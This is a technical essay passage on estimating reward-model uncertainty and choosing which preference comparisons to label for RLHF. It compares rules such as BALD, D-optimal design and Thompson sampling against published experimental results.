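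The evidence that these estimates are good comes mostly from joint predictions like those about the rabbit and the duck. On ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, Osband, Wen and colleagues made better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, using fewer parameters than two of those networks have together. *The Neural Testbed* (2021) found prior networks crucial for improving on plain ensembles. But it used artificial data and drew the prior networks from the same process that generated the data, an advantage that no developer of a reward model has. For reward models, Dwaracherla and colleagues compared their ten heads with a single head after 40,000 simulated labels. The ten heads predicted individual labels about as well as the single head and were much better at joint predictions. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this a sanity check, which seems fair, since it doesn't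 show how well the heads' disagreement identifies the comparisons that the reward model gets wrong.

Prior networks disagree at random, so their disagreement indicates a lack of labels but not the size of the error. The amount of disagreement also depends on the scale of the prior networks' outputs, which the developer has to tune. If the outputs are too small, the heads agree too early, and if they are too large, the heads may go on disagreeing about questions that annotators have already settled. Dwaracherla and colleagues tried three values for a similar setting and kept the one that performed best. The heads also can't use information that the backbone leaves out. If a correct and an incorrect tax answer have nearly identical embeddings, all 100 heads will probably give them nearly identical scores.

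### A Bayesian last layer

It is also possible to calculate the disagreement of infinitely many heads without training any of them, provided that each head is linear. The reward is then a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding z. A Bayesian treatment keeps a whole bell curve of plausible weights, centred on the best fit. The curve is narrow in the directions that the labels have pinned down and wide in the others. A matrix H records how much the labels have pinned down:

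H = λI + Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ

The sum runs over the labelled comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and the rejected answer, p is the predicted probability, and λ is a constant that represents the developer's confidence before any labels arrive. Statisticians call the sum the Fisher information. For a new pair whose embeddings differ by d, the uncertainty about the score difference is

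u = √(dᵀH⁻¹d)

Suppose embeddings have only two dimensions, length and tax expertise, with λ = 1 and the factor p(1 − p) left out for simplicity. After 99 labels on pairs that differ only by one unit of length, H is 100 in the length direction and still 1 in the tax direction. The uncertainty about a new pair is 1/√100 = 0.1 if the answers differ only by one unit of length, and 1 if they differ only by one unit of tax expertise. One more label about length would barely change the first figure, but one about tax expertise would cut the second to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

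The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even comparison and about 0.05 for one that the model predicts with 95% confidence, so labels on near-certain outcomes count for less. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving the factor out, because it changes whenever the weights do, which would mean recomputing the whole sum. Without it, as long as the embeddings stay fixed, the uncertainty depends only on which pairs the developer has labelled, not on what the annotators chose. The developer can therefore update the estimate as soon as a pair is sent for labelling, which is convenient when labels arrive in weekly batches, but a label that contradicts the model reduces its uncertainty just as much as one that confirms it.

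The method needs only one model and one matrix. For embeddings of 4,096 numbers, the matrix has about 17 million entries, which is small compared with a backbone with billions of parameters.

### How much better current estimators are

Current estimators need far less compute than Gleave and Irving's 42 models, but it is much less clear whether they are better at finding a reward model's errors. No published study seems to have repeated the correlation test, which gave a figure of 0.36, on reward models with prior networks or a Bayesian last layer.

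*RewardUQ* is the broadest comparison so far. It tested 20 small heads, a Bayesian last layer and two methods that change more of the model. One was an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights spread through a shared backbone. The other was Monte Carlo dropout, which scores each answer 20 times while randomly switching off parts of the network. Each estimator gave every answer a range of plausible rewards. If the ranges for two answers didn't overlap, the prediction of which was better counted as confident. The main score rewarded confident predictions that were right and penalised confident ones that were wrong.

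The Bayesian last layer did best in most settings, but the small heads beat it when the training data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by AI. The backbone mattered more than the estimator. Small heads and the Bayesian layer did much better on a backbone that had already learned from about 26 million preference pairs than on a general-purpose language model. On the general-purpose model, the adapters and dropout did better, but they needed so much computing that the researchers tested them only on models of up to 4 billion parameters. A developer on a budget would probably do best to start from somebody else's reward model and add an estimator that needs little computing.

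Calibration error was typically below 10%, and larger models tended to be overconfident. *RewardUQ* also checked the upper and lower limits on each predicted probability, and the actual frequencies rarely fell outside them. This test is lenient, since limits of 0% and 100% would pass it perfectly. The main score also depends on how wide the ranges are set. They extended two standard deviations either side of the predicted reward for the small heads and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian layer, so "confident" didn't mean quite the same thing for each method. *RewardUQ* did not use any of the estimates to choose what to label. *ActiveUltraFeedback*, a 2026 project from the same research group, does use uncertainty estimates this way, and it lists improving them as future work.

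Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They measured each method's average squared error on the half of the test answers for which its estimated uncertainty was lowest. Their own method predicts a range for each answer's rating and uses held-out data to adjust the ranges until they cover 90% of the true ratings, a technique called conformal prediction.

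| Squared error on the most confident half | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.611 | 1.481 | 0.173 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.437 | 0.949 | 0.073 |
| Ensemble | 0.433 | 0.473 | 0.110 |
| Pan and colleagues' method | 0.387 | 0.383 | 0.013 |

The ensemble's error was 29% to 68% lower than that of the random half, and the error of Pan and colleagues' method was 37% to 92% lower. These results don't establish a big advance on the correlation of 0.36, because the two tests measure different things. The models in the table predicted ratings of single answers, and each method made its own predictions, so some of the gain may come from better predictions rather than better knowledge of which ones to trust. The width of a range also includes aleatoric uncertainty. That suits Pan and colleagues' purpose, which was deciding when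 a policy should distrust a reward, but it makes the width less useful for deciding what to label.

The same confusion affects a test in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), which deliberately reversed some of the training labels. The paper's uncertainty estimate rose with the share of reversed labels, while two rival methods did not clearly show this pattern. A developer who wants to measure noise should prefer an estimate that rises with it, but a developer who wants to avoid paying for noisy comparisons may not.

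Calibration is still a problem in reward models that grade each step of a solution. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) combined an ensemble with a second network trained on held-out data, and reduced calibration error from 18.7% to 12.6%. That is still well above the best figures for ordinary comparisons.

The closest recent equivalents of the 0.36 come from world models, networks that predict what will happen next in a physical or simulated environment. In *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026), the rank correlation between an ensemble's disagreement and its error was 0.56 for predictions one step ahead. By the rough calculation above, a correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.36 would raise the average pick from the 68th percentile of error to about the 78th. The correlation fell to 0.41 after the researchers accounted for how much the objects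 were moving, and to about 0.2 for predictions 11 to 15 steps ahead.

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) found an even sharper drop, from a correlation of 0.678 in situations like those in the training data to 0.027 when the actions were random. If reward models behave similarly, disagreement will be least informative about the answers of a policy that has moved away from the training data, which are the answers a developer most needs new labels for. Combining disagreement with a measure of how close each case was to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone. A developer could try the same with reward models, since the embeddings needed to measure that distance are already available.

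## Rules for choosing which comparison to label

Most selection rules need only an ensemble's predictions. Their formulas look alike, but they can select completely different comparisons from the same pool of candidates.

### Entropy, variance and mutual information

Suppose an ensemble has five members, and each estimates the probability that annotators will prefer the first answer in a pair. The table shows three pairs. In pair C, annotators prefer the second answer, so all five members are wrong.

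| | Pair A | Pair B | Pair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' predictions | 0.5 from all five | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.95 from all five |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Variance | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.26 bits | 0 |

The simplest rule selects the pair with the highest predictive entropy. If p̄ is the average prediction, the entropy is

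H(p̄) = −p̄ log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) log₂(1 − p̄)

The prediction's entropy is 1 bit at 50% and falls to zero as the prediction approaches certainty, so the rule picks the pairs closest to 50%. It works with a single reward model, but it can't distinguish A from B. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) cites toy experiments in which an entropy rule kept selecting the noisiest cases.

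The variance rule separates A from B. It averages the squared distances between the M members' predictions p₁, …, p_M and their mean:

variance = (1/M) Σ (p_m − p̄)²

The distances for pair B are 0.4, 0.2, 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Their squares add up to 0.4, and dividing by five gives a variance of 0.08. (Dwaracherla and colleagues, who call this rule infomax, divide by M − 1 instead, which would give 0.10 but doesn't change the ranking.) Christiano and colleagues used this rule on Atari, and it is still in use. For each prompt, Asghari and colleagues sample sixteen answers, which make 120 possible pairs, and request a label for the pair with the highest variance across their 100 heads.

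The third rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), comes from Houlsby and colleagues. It subtracts the average entropy of the members' own predictions from the entropy of the average prediction:

BALD = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(p_m)

The members' entropies for pair B are 0.47, 0.88, 1, 0.88 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.74, so the score is 1 − 0.74 = 0.26 bits. For pair A, the score is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. The score is high only when the members are individually confident but disagree with each other.

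The result is the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters, or how much we should expect to learn from the label about which member is right. Calculating this directly would mean updating the model for every candidate and every possible label, so a million pairs would need two million updates. Houlsby and colleagues avoided this by using the symmetry of mutual information. Learning the label reduces uncertainty about the parameters by as much, on average, as learning the parameters would reduce uncertainty about the label, and calculating the second reduction takes only ordinary predictions.

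BALD and variance usually agree, but BALD gives more weight to disagreement about lopsided pairs. If two members give probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, the variance is 0.01 and the BALD score is 0.03 bits. If they give 0.75 and 0.95, the variance is still 0.01, but the BALD score is 0.06 bits.

A weakness of BALD is that it treats everything the model could learn as equally valuable. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) argues that uncertainty about parameters can differ from uncertainty about the predictions that matter, and that BALD ignores which inputs the model will face. If the pool contains prompts in an invented language, the ensemble members may disagree widely about them, and BALD will select them for labeling even if no user ever writes such a prompt.

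None of the three rules would select pair C while anything like B remained in the pool. Entropy ranks C last, and the other two rules score it zero, the same as A. Zero is reasonable for A if annotators split evenly, but C scores zero because of a known limitation of these two rules, which cannot detect errors that all the members share.

### Fisher information and D-optimal design

A label on one pair also changes the predictions for similar pairs. Rules based on Fisher information take this into account by using the matrix H from the Bayesian last layer. Each labelled pair adds p(1 − p)ddᵀ to H, where d is the difference between the two answers' embeddings. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, propose choosing comparisons by D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments. It selects the batch that makes the determinant of H as large as possible, which shrinks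 the volume of the region of plausible weights. For a single new pair, the determinant becomes

det(H + p(1 − p)ddᵀ) = det(H) × (1 + p(1 − p)u²)

where u is the Bayesian last layer's uncertainty about the score difference. The best single pair is therefore the one with the largest p(1 − p)u². The factor u² is large when the answers differ in a way that past labels haven't covered, and p(1 − p) is largest when the predicted outcome is even. Shen and colleagues compare a lopsided pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about how good either of them is.

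In the earlier example with two features, H was 100 in the length direction and 1 in the tax direction. Labelling an evenly matched pair whose answers differ by one unit of length would raise the determinant of H by 0.25%, while labelling an evenly matched pair whose answers differ by one unit of tax expertise would raise it by 25%. If the model gave one of the tax answers a 95% chance of being preferred, the gain would drop to about 5%.

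D-optimal design could select pair C, but only if C's u² were more than five times that of an evenly matched pair, to make up for its low p(1 − p). C's u² could be that large if nobody has labelled that kind of answer and the five members agree only by coincidence, but not if the labels have covered it and the model has learned the wrong thing from them.

Several other rules are variations on this formula. Shen and colleagues' basic version counts only the information in the new batch, while a "past-aware" version adds the information from earlier labels. A developer who left out p(1 − p) could plan a whole campaign before the first label arrives. BALD is also closely related. If the plausible weights follow a bell curve, their entropy falls as the logarithm of the determinant rises, so minimising the entropy is the same as D-optimal design.

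Finding the best batch exactly is infeasible, because there are more than 10^1,000 ways to choose 500 pairs from 20,000. Shen and colleagues use a shortcut. They start with every candidate included, calculate how fast the determinant would fall if they reduced each candidate's weight slightly, and keep the candidates for which it would fall fastest.

### Keeping a batch varied

BALD was designed to choose one label at a time, with retraining after each. When it is used to choose a batch, it usually takes the pairs with the highest scores, which *BatchBALD* (2019) points out is the same as scoring the batch by the sum of its pairs' individual scores. A thousand similar tax questions can fill a weekly batch this way, because each gets its full score however many others the batch already contains.

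A rule based on the determinant of H handles such duplicates better. If we again leave out the factor p(1 − p) and H starts at 1 in the tax direction, the first tax label doubles the information in that direction, an identical second one raises it by half, and the tenth adds only 10%. By then a pair on another subject will probably add more.

Rules that score pairs one by one need a separate diversity term. Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, add one to BALD and call the result BAL-PM:

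score = BALD + β × (entropy of the selected prompts)

Here entropy measures how widely the prompts are spread in the embedding space, and β sets how much that counts. In practice, a candidate's entropy term depends on the distance from its prompt to its nearest neighbours among all the prompts, which stays the same, and on the number of nearby prompts the developer has already selected. Each new pick raises this number for its neighbours, which lowers their scores. The algorithm can therefore fill a batch without retraining the reward model between picks.

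The diversity term depends on the language model's embeddings rather than the preference labels, so it still works when the ensemble's uncertainty estimates are poor. But it spreads the labelling budget across prompts rather than kinds of answer, and it may favour unusual examples simply because they are far from the rest.

Dwaracherla and colleagues and Asghari and colleagues get variety more simply, by drawing prompts at random and using the rule only to choose which two answers to compare. This prevents a thousand tax questions from filling a batch, but the developer can't concentrate on the prompts where the reward model is weakest.

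### Rules that choose between answers to one prompt

A developer may mainly want to find the best answers, or to build a dataset that trains the policy well, rather than to learn as much as possible about the reward model. Suppose the policy has written four answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives each a range of plausible scores.

| | Average score | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
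| Answer 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Answer 2 | 2.3 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Answer 3 | −1.0 | −3.0 | 1.0 |
| Answer 4 | −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 |

*ActiveUltraFeedback* sets the upper and lower limits on an answer's score at the ensemble's average plus or minus β times its standard deviation. The highest plausible chance that one answer beats another uses the first answer's upper limit and the second's lower limit, and the lowest plausible chance uses the reverse. The paper's version of infomax selects the pair with the largest gap between these two probabilities. Here it would compare answers 3 and 4, because answer 3's chance of winning could be anywhere from 18% to 97%. Both answers are almost certainly poor, so the label would do little to identify the best answer, a criticism that Dwaracherla and colleagues make of infomax.

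Their preferred alternative is double Thompson sampling, which picks one head of the ensemble at random and takes the answer it scores highest, then does the same with another head. If the two answers are the same, it draws again, and after a set number of failures it picks the second answer at random. *ActiveUltraFeedback* instead draws a score for each answer from anywhere in that answer's range, without using a head. With enough redraws, either version will compare answers 1 and 2, since neither 3 nor 4 can score highest.

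Two rules from *ActiveUltraFeedback* look for a large gap in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the best answer in one random draw and the worst in another. In the example it would compare answers 1 and 4 about 63% of the time. DeltaUCB makes no random draws. It selects the pair with the highest plausible chance of a win:

largest σ(upper limit of the first answer − lower limit of the second)

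That pair is answers 1 and 3, where the chance could be as high as 99.8%. The rule picks answer 3 over answer 4 because answer 3 could turn out to be worse, even though answer 4 has a lower average. Both rules are based on a hypothesis from earlier work that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either of them is.

A rule that selects the pair with the largest predicted gap would choose C before A and B, because C's prediction of 95% corresponds to a gap of 2.9 points. The label would then reveal the model's mistake. But the same rule would also lead to many labels that only confirm correct predictions.

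### Near-ties against large gaps

The case for labelling near-ties starts with the Bradley-Terry formula. If the score difference rises by 0.1, the predicted preference rises by about 2.5 percentage points from 50%, but by only about 0.5 points from 95%. Choices between evenly matched answers are therefore more sensitive to the scores, by a factor of p(1 − p). They are also noisier, since the variance of a single choice is p(1 − p) too. The information in a label is the squared sensitivity divided by the variance:

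(p(1 − p))² ÷ p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)

One label carries 0.25 units of information when the reward model gives a response a 50% chance of being preferred, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. These figures already account for the noise in labels on near-ties, so that noise alone is not a reason to avoid them. Near-ties are still the most informative when annotators are sometimes careless, because if they answered at random 10% of the time, the information would fall by 19% at 50% and by 55% at 95%.

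Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, give a different reason for favouring near-ties. They want the reward model to pick the right winner in every pair, so they look at whether the range of plausible score differences includes zero. A difference of 3 ± 2 is very uncertain, but the first answer wins anywhere in that range. A difference of 0.2 ± 0.5 is known more precisely, yet either answer could be better. Their greedy rule selects the pair with the largest value of

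width − |estimated difference|

where the width is the number after the ± sign. The first pair gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the rule selects the second. Ordinary D-optimal design takes no account of whether the range includes zero.

Near-ties take many votes to settle. If 55% of annotators prefer one answer, a developer needs about 270 labels on that pair for a 95% chance that the majority picks it. If 90% prefer it, three labels are enough. *ActiveUltraFeedback* argues that pairs with large quality gaps give a clearer training signal, and that double Thompson sampling provides weak supervision because it often compares two strong answers.

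The p(1 − p) formula measures how precisely a label pins down the scores, whereas *ActiveUltraFeedback* tests which pairs make good training data. The formula also assumes that annotators choose with Bradley-Terry odds. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, an AI judge scores each answer separately and the higher score wins, so the label isn't a random draw with those odds. Human annotators can violate the assumption too. If they settle close calls by picking the longer answer, a budget spent on near-ties will mostly train the reward model to score longer answers higher.

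*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) also favors near-ties. Its practical method asks for a human label only if the predicted gap is below a threshold, such as 1.5 points, which corresponds to a prediction of 82%. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its text and results match this version.) Above the threshold, the model trains on its own prediction as if an annotator had confirmed it. This adds a risk, because training would reinforce a wrong prediction such as the one for pair C.

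### What the theory guarantees

Some of these rules have a proven upper limit on the number of labels they need. The proofs assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Õ means "at most on the order of", ignoring constants and logarithms.

Ji and colleagues prove two bounds for a method that requests a label only when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold:

regret = Õ(d²/Δ) and labels = Õ(d²/Δ²)

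Regret is the total reward lost by choosing answers other than the best one. The gap Δ is the smallest difference in reward between a best answer and any worse answer. The bounds on regret and on labels don't grow with the number of prompts, so at some point the method can stop asking for labels. Halving Δ quadruples the bound on labels. But with d = 4,096 features and Δ = 0.1, d²/Δ² is already about 1.7 billion, so the bound is too large to help set a budget.

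Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, study a rule that selects the prompt and pair of answers with the largest u. After T labels, the reward lost on the worst prompt is at most

Õ(d√(κ/T))

so halving the bound takes about four times as many labels. The constant κ is the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)). It is about 21 if no pair is more lopsided than 95%, and about 101 if some reach 99%.

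Das and colleagues also prove that uniform sampling can fail to improve at all on the worst prompt. In their example, labels on all but one of N prompts provide the same information, and the last prompt requires different information. With a million prompts and 10,000 labels, a random sample has about a 99% chance of missing the odd prompt, and the reward model then gets that prompt wrong by a fixed amount. Their rule would find it by the second label, because the odd prompt points in a direction that the first label didn't cover. The uniformly trained model is still right on the other 999,999 prompts, so the failure matters if the odd prompt is dangerous, but hardly at all if the developer cares about average quality.

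Those bounds describe the worst case, whereas Zhao and Jun's depends on the particular set of pairs. Its leading term is proportional to

ρ* = min over allocations of [max over pairs of (uncertainty² ÷ true score difference²)]

An allocation divides the labels among the pairs, and the uncertainty is how unsure that division would leave us about each pair's score difference. The best allocation makes the hardest pair as easy as possible. Zhao and Jun also prove a lower limit for any method that reliably finds every winner. If no pair is more lopsided than about 95%, ρ* is at most about 3 times the quantity in that limit. The full bound has further terms for a warm-up phase and for keeping the estimates valid.

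The choice of rule could greatly change the number of labels needed. Suppose each of d pairs tests a different feature, and all the score differences are 1 except for one near-tie of size ε. A rule that only reduces the largest uncertainty needs about d/ε² labels, because it treats every pair as if it were the near-tie. Zhao and Jun's greedy rule needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Half of those 200 labels go to the near-tie, though, where a wrong answer would lose only 0.1 points of reward. Zhao and Jun justify this by arguing that a reward model should rank all answers correctly, not just find the best.

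Their main guarantee also requires labels whose selection didn't depend on earlier labels. After choosing its comparisons, the algorithm therefore sends the whole list to annotators a second time, a step the greedy rule skips.

Large neural networks break the assumptions behind all three results. Human preferences may not be a weighted sum of the features in a language model's last layer, and if training updates the backbone, those features change. Shen and colleagues conjecture that good embeddings come close enough to make linear methods useful. Ji and colleagues state that their theory doesn't carry over to their practical method, which replaces the linear uncertainty with the model's predicted gap.

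The noise model is just as doubtful. All three papers assume that every annotator chooses with the same odds, given the two scores. Melo and colleagues put typical agreement between annotators at 60% to 75%, and some of the disagreement must come from people who want different things, which a single score can't represent. Ji and colleagues and Zhao and Jun also need the smallest gap between scores to be above zero, but real pools contain answers that are equally good. Ji and colleagues' method must also be given that gap in advance or search for a value that works.

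If the linear model is wrong, extra labels may make the estimates more precise without making them right. Zhao and Jun's main algorithm removes a pair from its list of unresolved pairs once the estimated gap is large enough. Under their assumptions, the estimated winner is then almost certainly correct. If those assumptions fail, the algorithm could remove a pair whose estimated winner is wrong and never revisit it.

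## Results when labels are chosen from a fixed pool

The proofs don't show how many labels a selection rule will save on a large neural network, so researchers have to measure it. In the simplest experiment, the pool of candidate answers is fixed in advance, and the methods differ only in which pairs they send for labelling. In these experiments, selecting pairs by uncertainty alone has rarely beaten selecting them at random. Rules that also take into account diversity or large gaps in quality have done better.

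### Thirty models and one label per prompt

The broadest test is *ActiveUltraFeedback*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The researchers had 30 open models, with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, answer about 60,000 prompts. Each selection rule then chose one of the 435 possible pairs of answers to each prompt. An AI judge, Qwen3 235B, labelled the pair by scoring both answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The researchers estimated uncertainty with 20 small heads on a frozen Skywork reward model and retrained the heads after every 64 prompts.

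They then used each set of labels to train a new reward model and to fine-tune a policy with DPO, both starting from the same language model with 8 billion parameters. They tested the reward model on RewardBench 2, which checks whether a reward model scores the best answers highest, and averaged the policy's scores on four tests covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat quality. Before training, the language model scored 0.290 on RewardBench 2 and averaged 0.506 on the four tests. The table shows how much each set of labels added to these scores.

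| How the pair was chosen | Judge's average score, preferred answer | Judge's average score, rejected answer | Reward model's gain | Policy's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 0.278 | 0.046 |
| Infomax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 0.297 | 0.016 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.9 | 4.6 | 0.224 | 0.023 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.312 | 0.127 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 0.339 | 0.120 |
| Best and worst of all 30 answers | 4.9 | 1.6 | 0.318 | 0.111 |
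| Always the same two Qwen models | 4.5 | 2.9 | 0.100 | 0.137 |

Infomax chooses pairs only by uncertainty. Its reward model beat the one trained on random pairs by 0.019, but the researchers count differences below 0.02 on this benchmark as noise. Its policy was worse than the one from random pairs by at least 0.008, the smallest difference they count as real on the four tests.

The experiment was repeated on three other collections of 80,000 to 272,000 prompts. Infomax's reward model beat random choice by 0.021 and 0.031 on two and lost by 0.054 on the largest. Its average lead across all four collections was 0.004, and its policy lost to random choice on every collection.

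The judge's scores suggest why. Infomax mostly picked answers from small, old models because their quality is erratic and so hard to predict. The preferred answer in its pairs scored only 3.7 on average, so DPO steered the policy towards mediocre answers. Double Thompson sampling had the opposite problem, since both answers in its pairs were usually excellent. DRTS and DeltaUCB paired a strong answer with a weak one, with an average score gap of 2.6 to 2.8 points, compared with 1.0 for random pairs.

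Most of the policy's improvement under these two rules came from chat quality and truthfulness. DeltaUCB gained 0.040 on maths and 0.025 on instruction following, not far from the 0.024 and 0.028 that random pairs gave.

### Why fine-tuning needs fewer labels than reward modelling

Policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB outperformed policies trained on 60,000 random ones, so selection reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of at least 6. Reward models improved more gradually, needing about 40,000 chosen labels to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection, a factor of 1.5.

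DPO gains little after a few thousand pairs, probably because the starting model can already write both good and bad answers and training mostly has to shift it towards the good ones. Almost any pair in which one answer is clearly better pushes it that way. A reward model keeps improving as the labels cover more kinds of answer, probably because it has to rank other models' answers on subjects from maths to safety, and learning to recognise a bad proof does little to help it recognise dangerous advice.

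The last row of the table fits this explanation. The method there always compares an answer from Qwen3 0.6B with one from Qwen3 32B and assumes that the larger model's answer is better, so it needs no labels. It produced the best policy and by far the worst reward model. A reward model can fit such data by learning to recognise the larger model's style, which doesn't help it judge other models' answers. *ActiveUltraFeedback* also attributes the poor reward model to a lack of diversity, and notes that random choice, which draws on all 30 models, works well for reward modelling.

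### How firm the large-gap results are

DeltaUCB's gain of 0.339 on RewardBench 2 is probably too high. When the researchers repeated the selection with five random seeds, the average gain was 0.282 (standard deviation 0.011), practically the same as the 0.278 from random choice.

Tuning may explain part of the drop. The researchers tried up to 12 combinations of settings for each uncertainty-based rule and kept the one that did best on the benchmark itself, whereas random choice has no settings to tune. If the runs vary by 0.011, picking the best of 12 adds nearly 0.02 by luck. That could account for all of infomax's lead over random choice, but only a third of the difference between DeltaUCB's two figures. DeltaUCB beat random choice on all four prompt collections, by 0.023 to 0.061, so I expect a real but small advantage for reward models.

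The policy's advantage held up better. With DPO, the average gain over five seeds was 0.101 for DeltaUCB and 0.114 for DRTS, still more than twice the 0.046 from random pairs. But the advantage depends on the training algorithm. With SimPO, an alternative to DPO, random pairs gained 0.166 and DeltaUCB 0.175, a difference well within the noise. With IPO, another alternative, random pairs gained 0.123 and DeltaUCB 0.126, and only DRTS kept a clear lead, at 0.158. Infomax with IPO cut the model's maths score from 0.758 to 0.001. Random pairs with SimPO produced a better policy than any selection rule did with DPO, and switching algorithms requires no extra labels. The large-gap rules still reached their best scores with far fewer labels.

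Other work favours close pairs. Zhao and Jun report that their near-tie rules beat existing methods on real preference datasets, both in the reward model's accuracy and in picking the best of several answers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) took four existing preference datasets and selected the pairs whose two answers received similar rewards from a DPO model. It found that reward models and policies trained on these pairs were better than those trained on pairs chosen by other methods.

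These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different gaps. *ActiveUltraFeedback* reports the gap between a judge's scores, while the other two methods use the gap that a model currently predicts. If one answer is much better than the other but the model fails to predict this, the judge's gap is large and the predicted gap is small. Both findings suggest that such a pair would make good training data.

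### Human labels on summaries

The best evidence with real human labels comes from Melo and colleagues (2024). They tested BAL-PM, which adds a diversity term to BALD, on the same pool of Reddit summaries where Gleave and Irving had found no benefit from active learning. They trained an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen 7-billion-parameter language model, revealed 320 labels at a time until they had about 24,000, and averaged the results over five runs.

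On Reddit summaries, BAL-PM matched random choice with about 33% fewer labels. The saving was almost the same with much larger language models, at 32% with 70 billion parameters and 31% with 140 billion. On summaries of news articles, a type of text not in the pool, BAL-PM needed 68% fewer labels than random choice.

BALD without the diversity term saved no labels on the Reddit summaries at any model size, though it helped on the news articles. The pool had about 92,000 pairs but only about 14,000 distinct prompts. Only 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were unique, and the first batch included one post about a couple's plans at least ten times. BAL-PM's batches contained almost no repeats until it began to run out of new prompts.

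The large saving in labels corresponds to a small improvement in predictions. On the Reddit test, most of the progress was a drop in loss from roughly 0.63 to 0.61, where guessing would give 0.69. When the learning curve is that flat, it takes thousands of randomly chosen labels to produce a tiny improvement. Melo and colleagues also had 33,083 labelled comparisons set aside for tuning the method and deciding when to stop training, more than the method itself selected. A developer starting without any labels would have to buy a validation set too, though probably a smaller one. They measured only the reward model's predictions, so the experiment doesn't show whether the saving carries over to a policy.

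### Larger savings with simulated annotators

Tests with simulated annotators have produced bigger savings in labels, though these may not carry over to people. Das and colleagues (2024) used a pool of 5,000 pairs of film reviews, with a classifier as the annotator that always preferred the more positive text. A small reward model based on GPT-2 was more accurate after 250 labels chosen by their method than after 2,000 random ones, a saving of more than eightfold. A policy trained on a reward model that had seen 500 chosen labels also won 60% of comparisons against one trained on a reward model that had seen 2,000 random labels.

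The second test used conversations from Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, with an existing reward model as the annotator. With 2,000 labels for each policy, the one trained with the paper's method again won 60% of the comparisons, as judged by the same reward model that supplied the labels. But the training pool was built to make careful selection matter. Near-ties made up about 43% of the available conversations and 56% of the pool, while the share of clear-cut pairs fell from 19% to 12.5%.

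In a broader study in 2025, Shen and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing pairs, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and the same Anthropic data. They again used existing reward models as annotators. In each round, they used the selection rules to pick between 125 and 1,000 pairs from about 20,000 candidates. They then checked how well the new reward model ranked 500 answers to each test prompt, and how good its top-ranked answer was.

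D-optimal design and its past-aware version performed best, ahead of both the entropy rule, which selects pairs the model scores about equally, and a rule that selects pairs with the largest predicted gap. Their results also varied less from run to run than those of the other methods. Both versions did better with smaller batches. The reward model was a small network on top of stored embeddings, so retraining it on 10,000 labels took only a few minutes. A developer who receives labels weekly would be kept from using smaller batches by the vendor's schedule rather than by computing time.

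Shen and colleagues also tried comparisons across prompts, where the annotator judges whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another. In most cases every method learned faster this way, and the entropy rule improved the most. A plausible reason is that evenly matched answers to the same prompt are often similar, so the label shows little beyond which is slightly better, while evenly matched answers to different prompts can differ in almost every respect. Both kinds of pair have a high p(1 − p) in the formula p(1 − p)u², but pairs from different prompts also tend to have a high u.

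It isn't clear that people could reliably compare answers to different prompts. A reward model can score a tax answer and a Python answer separately and subtract, but an annotator would have to decide whether the tax answer is better as tax advice than the Python answer is as code. Standard DPO can't use these comparisons because the term that depends on the prompt no longer cancels.

### How a pool can defeat selection

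A pool can make selection useless by repeating prompts or by containing many questions that the model can't learn to answer. *Mind Your Outliers!* (Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) tested eight active learning methods on questions about photographs, using five models and four datasets. No method reliably beat random choice, and some did worse.

The models never learned 25% to 30% of the questions, however often they saw the answers. Some required reading the words on a car, for example, and others required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol usually stands for. The models stayed uncertain about them, so the uncertainty rules kept choosing them. BALD did too, because the versions of the model it compared kept making different predictions. Even rules that favored diverse questions picked them, because they were unlike the rest of the pool. Random choice wasted labels on them only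 in proportion to their share of the pool.

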